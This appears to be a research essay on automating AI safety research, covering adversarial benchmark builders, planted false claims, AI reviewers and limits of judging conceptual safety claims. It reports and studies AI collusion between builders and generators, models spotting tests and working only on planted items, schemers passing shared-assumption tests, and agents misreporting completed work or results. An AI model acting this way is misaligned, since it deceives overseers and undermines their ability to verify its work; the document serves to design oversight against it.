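Rotating the pairings makes it harder for two sides to return favours. A builder that meets the same generator 150 times could benefit from going easy on it, if the generator then made its own faults easy to find. The builder has much less reason to do so if it meets a different opponent each time and doesn't know which one. The hall of fame method in coevolution similarly brings back old opponents, and it reduced cycling in robot experiments. Rotation works badly if every generator is a copy of the same model,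 because the builder then faces the same opponent each time.

### Planting false claims

These measures don't show how many false claims still get through, but the organisers can find out by mixing methods they know to be faulty in with the real submissions. One might have an undertrained baseline, another might use test data during training, and a third might reduce false answers by refusing difficult questions. The share the builder catches is an estimate of its detection rate.

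Two studies, one by Litvak and one by Zubeldia and colleagues, have tried this on AI reviewers of papers. Zubeldia and colleagues planted 357 errors, from subtle to blatant, in 30 papers. Given the same short instruction, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors in the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. Organisers who picked one of these models without testing it could have missed most of the errors.

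The researchers also gave every system a clean copy of each paper, since a reviewer that objects to everything would catch every planted error. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the objections to clean copies were false alarms. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, and the best system in that study made 512 comments on ten papers to find 71 errors. A contest would also need some sound methods, preferably ones whose gains people had already confirmed.

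Suppose the organisers plant 50 false claims and the builder catches 40. Its detection rate is about 80%, with a margin of error of 11 percentage points. If it has also caught 40 false claims that the organisers didn't plant, it has probably missed about ten more, provided that unplanted claims are as easy to find as planted ones.

Planted claims can also show whether two builders share blind spots. If each builder misses 20% of 200 planted claims, they should both miss about 8 of them when their misses are independent and about 24 when their misses have a correlation of 0.5, which is a large enough difference to detect. With only 50 planted claims, the expected numbers are 2 and 6, and chance could easily hide the difference.

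Planted claims can make collusion unprofitable. Suppose one claim in ten is planted, and a builder gains one unit each time it goes easy on one of the others. If it goes easy on every claim, it gains nine units for each planted claim it lets through, so it loses overall if the penalty for each planted claim is more than nine units.

Planted claims work as a check only if the builder can't tell them from real ones. A model that has learned to do what its grader rewards has a strong incentive to look for signs of a test, and might work hard only on the claims that seem artificial. Planted claims should therefore come from the same agents as the real ones, with similar code and write-ups, and the organisers should never reveal which claims were planted.

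A harder problem is that the test can only include faults that somebody thinks of. Both studies used AI to help create their errors, so they might have left out kinds of error that AI models overlook. The best source of new planted claims is probably faults that the builders missed. When a published method later turns out to be wrong, the organisers can reproduce its fault in a different method and see whether the next builder catches it.

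## Research claims that no benchmark can settle

The organisers can plant a false claim only if they already know that it is false. Nobody knows whether some of the most important claims in AI safety are true. For example, a company may want to know whether its next model would deceive people if it could get away with it, but the company can't safely find out by giving the model that chance.

### Empirical, formal and conceptual research

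The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts *alignment research*, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, by how people can check it. Empirical research makes predictions that an experiment can test, such as that a training recipe will cut false answers by 20%. Formal research uses mathematics or logic. For example, one can prove that a method generator paid g² − (g − c)², where g is the actual gain and c is the gain it claims, earns most on average by claiming exactly the gain it expects.

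Conceptual research has neither kind of check, so people can only judge it by thinking it through and debating it. One example is the argument that a model far more capable than today's would behave well only until it could escape human control.

Carlsmith sorts claims by the checks available for them, whatever kind of thinking produced them. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual advance, but it counts as empirical here because astronomers could test it against the orbit of Mercury. Claims can also change category. Early ideas for supervising AIs smarter than their supervisors were only arguments, but researchers can now try many of them on real models.

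Many claims combine parts that can be tested or proved with parts that need judgment. The proof about the payment rule doesn't show that the measured gain is what people care about. A *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, may cite hundreds of experiments, but somebody still has to judge how far they apply to the system in question. A benchmark builder can't make that judgment by testing the experiments, and neither can a program such as Lean by checking a proof.

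### How unseen errors could add up

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research could lead a company to believe that a dangerous model is safe, even if no research agent is trying to sabotage the work. The paper considers a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to estimate the probability that the next model isn't *scheming*, which means pursuing a hidden goal. If the estimate is high enough, the company puts the new model to work, and that model helps to assess its successor.

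Producing such an estimate involves tasks that lack clear success criteria and that people systematically misjudge. A task without clear criteria can still be easy to supervise. For example, people can't easily define what makes a picture show a bus, but they recognise one reliably. They are much less reliable at deciding what an honesty test on a current model implies about a future one. Agents trained on people's approval will learn to make the errors that people approve of, and reviewers with the same blind spots will miss them.

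In most sciences, later work exposes such errors. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory led the field to abandon the idea. In alignment research, the correction may come too late, because a mistaken assessment could lead developers to release a dangerous model first.

An assessment can also be wrong even when every study behind it is sound. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being a schemer, and ten tests all clear it. Each test always clears an honest model and clears a schemer half the time. If the tests are independent, the chance that the model is scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten tests rely on the same assumption about how models behave, and every test will clear a schemer if that assumption is wrong. If the assumption has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance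 of scheming is still about 9%, and ninety more tests of the same kind would hardly change it.

Bowkis and colleagues' argument is itself conceptual, since no experiment has measured how many such errors would go undetected. As evidence that agents make errors on hard work, they cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely said it had completed impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples. They accept that many of today's errors are fairly easy to catch.

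### Would an opposing builder catch them?

Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why errors in AI research may be harder to spot than errors in human research. An opposing builder would help with two of them. First, agents can write far more than people can read, but builders can work as fast as the agents. Second, AIs make mistakes people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A builder that suspects this can rename the file and rerun the experiment.

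The other reasons apply to the builder as well. When no test can decide a dispute, the builder earns its reward by persuading a judge, so it will learn to make convincing objections, whether or not they are correct. Leading models also share many blind spots, even when they come from different companies. And if a safety argument is too complicated for people to follow, they may not be able to follow the objection to it either.

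Somebody must also judge the builder's work, for example by deciding whether a new honesty benchmark measures honesty. Bowkis and colleagues warn that a flaw in a metric designed by agents would spread to all the research that optimises it. Separating the roles makes it harder for an agent to choose a metric that favours its own method, but doesn't help anyone see whether the metric is right.

In *debate*, an established proposal for such disputes, two AIs argue and a person judges only the step that decides their disagreement. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because some steps will still be hard to judge and current versions of debate have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

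A builder could still help a great deal by testing the assumption that the ten tests share. If an experiment reduced the chance that the assumption is wrong from 10% to 1%, the chance of scheming would fall from 9% to about 1%. Organisers should therefore pay more for testing one assumption behind ten results than for challenging the results one by one. This works only if the assumption is about existing models.

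### Paying for objections

Where no test is possible, a benchmark-building AI could write objections, and the organisers could pay for good ones. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, argue that people can rate an objection more reliably than they can settle the question it addresses. Their dataset has 951 critiques of arguments in fields such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety. Experts rated each critique on several scales, including how central its target is to the argument and how much damage it does.

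One of the arguments is supposed to derive a moral conclusion from plain facts: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique in the dataset is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is wrong because that premise only reports her belief. A better critique is that the moral claim enters with the second premise. Three experts rated the strength of the wrong critique at 0, 0 and 0.1 out of 1, while Claude Opus 4 rated it at 0.9.

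Opus 4 is an old model, and Cooper and colleagues found that models with stronger general capabilities rate critiques better. But a benchmark-building AI rewarded by a judge like Opus 4 could get a nearly perfect score for a bad objection.

A correct objection can also be unimportant. Four experts gave one critique of an argument for approval voting nearly perfect marks for correctness and clarity, but only about 0.3 overall, largely because it attacked a side issue. Organisers should therefore score objections as Cooper and colleagues do, by multiplying strength by centrality. One person supplied almost two-thirds of the dataset's ratings, so a judge trained on it would learn that person's opinions along with any general skill. The team's *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (2026) combines the dataset with two other benchmarks of conceptual reasoning.

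### Can AIs judge safety proposals?

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models share experienced researchers' judgment of safety research that nobody has done yet. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, such as why defences that score well on a benchmark fail against new attacks. Ten researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. They then discussed disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

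At first the researchers barely agreed. When one preferred a proposal to another, the others shared that preference 53% of the time. After the discussions, agreement was 68% for preferences held with strong confidence. For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They estimate that other researchers would agree with these preferences 77% of the time.

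Claude Fable 5 did best of the 19 models, matching 60% of the labels. That may be partly luck, since the best of 19 models guessing independently on 92 pairs would typically score about 60%. But Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% as it did more reasoning, which suggests some ability. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general benchmarks for AI agents.

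The models were clearly biased towards judging a proposal by how well it answered its question, even though they and the researchers had the same instructions not to focus on this. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Removing the question from the prompt raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points, so a better set-up might close some of the gap with people.

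A reader of *TASTE* objected that neither side had a fair chance. By the reader's estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 wrote very little and couldn't search the web. The labels also record what ten researchers preferred, and a proposal they disliked might still have led to good research.

Models do far better when experiments give them a score. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed experiments for eight AI research problems, and a fixed coding agent ran them. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt by human experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found a similar divide in political science, where the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published but mostly fail to choose better questions.

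Making the judge harsher doesn't solve the problem. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked models to judge 1,099 machine-learning proposals reconstructed from conference submissions. The models approved weak proposals 74% of the time. Aggressive instructions mostly made them reject sound proposals instead, and a builder rewarded for every objection could also reject sound proposals.

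### Reviewers who can see the code

AI reviewers have more evidence to use once the research is finished. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues checked AI reviews of conference papers against citations and acceptance decisions. When comparing two papers, the best system agreed with these measures 83% of the time. But a paper can look good and still be inaccurate about what was done.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, had three agents write 117 papers in 13 areas of computer science, using a simple system called ResearchArena. One AI reviewer, which saw only the papers, gave Claude Code's an average of 5.45 on a scale from 0 to 10, slightly above the 5.42 it gave to typical human submissions to a leading conference. However, this reviewer was poor at telling good papers from bad. It scored accepted human papers only 0.25 points above rejected ones, while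 human reviewers had scored them 1.52 points higher.

The three agents then reviewed every paper with access to the code and logs. The average score fell by 0.85 points for Claude Code and by 0.42 for OpenAI's Codex. Part of the drop may be due to the change in reviewers and instructions, since no reviewer scored the same papers with and without the code.

The strongest evidence comes from people who compared the papers with the files and found results or settings that didn't match in 5% of Codex's papers, 31% of Claude Code's and 77% of Kimi Code's. None of the 117 papers met the standard of a top conference. The agents ran on models from early 2026, so agents running on newer models may misreport less.

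These human reviewers deliberately focused on integrity rather than novelty, because they could check whether a number matched a file but could not objectively judge whether an idea was new. A builder with full access to the code could do the same integrity checks. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of papers in the Nature journals, experts often praised the AI reviewers for checking code. One wrote that this was the only thing the AI reviewers did better than the human ones, though another thought an AI review was the best of all the reviews.

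### The case for measuring what people can measure

Much useful safety research does produce a score. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) lists several examples, including resistance to jailbreaks and contests to find a model's hidden flaws. Anyone can check the score, so people can delegate such tasks even to an AI they don't trust. Anthropic's agents have already reduced ten measurable failures this way. Delegating these tasks would give researchers more time to work out how AI could cause harm, design new metrics and interpret surprising results.

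Carlsmith goes further and hopes that progress on research that people can test will help them automate the rest. For example, a reliable method for detecting when a model is lying would make the model's arguments about safety easier to trust. Other sciences also need AIs that can tell whether an experiment measures what it is meant to measure, so companies have commercial reasons to improve this judgment.

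This is a good reason to automate the measurable work first, but more time won't settle every disagreement. frmsaul accepts that people must still decide which metrics are worth improving, and that some questions are hard to turn into a score, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. Even the measurable tasks require judgment, because somebody has to choose which kinds of bad behaviour to look for, much as Meta's agents needed a detailed brief to build a hard benchmark.

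### Turning an argument into predictions

The split can help by making both sides say what they expect to see. Baig and colleagues sorted the reasons researchers in their study disagreed. About a third of the disagreements came from misreading, unclear writing or not knowing about earlier work, which a careful opponent could point out. Another 23% came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would work in new settings, and experiments could test some of these. A further 21% came from differences in how researchers weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success, which no experiment can settle.

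Suppose a safety case relies on the claim that a lie detector developed on today's model will work on the next one. Nobody can test this yet, but the builder can run the same kind of test on models that already exist. It has the generator develop a detector using only an older model, then tries the detector, unchanged, on a newer one. If detectors developed this way fail, the safety case loses its support.

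If they work, their success is weaker evidence than it looks. By the formula used for repeated attempts without feedback, nine successes in nine such trials would still be compatible with a 28% chance of failure next time. That figure also assumes the next model resembles the earlier ones. A model that could recognise the test and hide its lies would break the pattern of successes without warning.

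*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the scientific literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. The comparison gives a clear score, but it measures how well models predict what researchers will do, which may differ from what researchers should do.

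Organisers can also measure how well people and AIs judge research together. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team use an agent to hide errors in research papers while another team looks for them with AI help. They also suggest using research projects that finished after a model's training data ends, because people know the outcome but it isn't in the training data. Both methods would show which errors of judgment escape review, at least where somebody knows the answer.

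If organisers reward only measured results, a generator will tend to replace "this model is honest" with "this model scores 95% on an honesty test". They should keep the original claim on record and mark it as undecided until there is evidence that a high score on the test shows the model is honest. A builder's failure to find an objection isn't such evidence, because although anyone can check a flaw the builder points out, nobody can check that it hasn't missed one.
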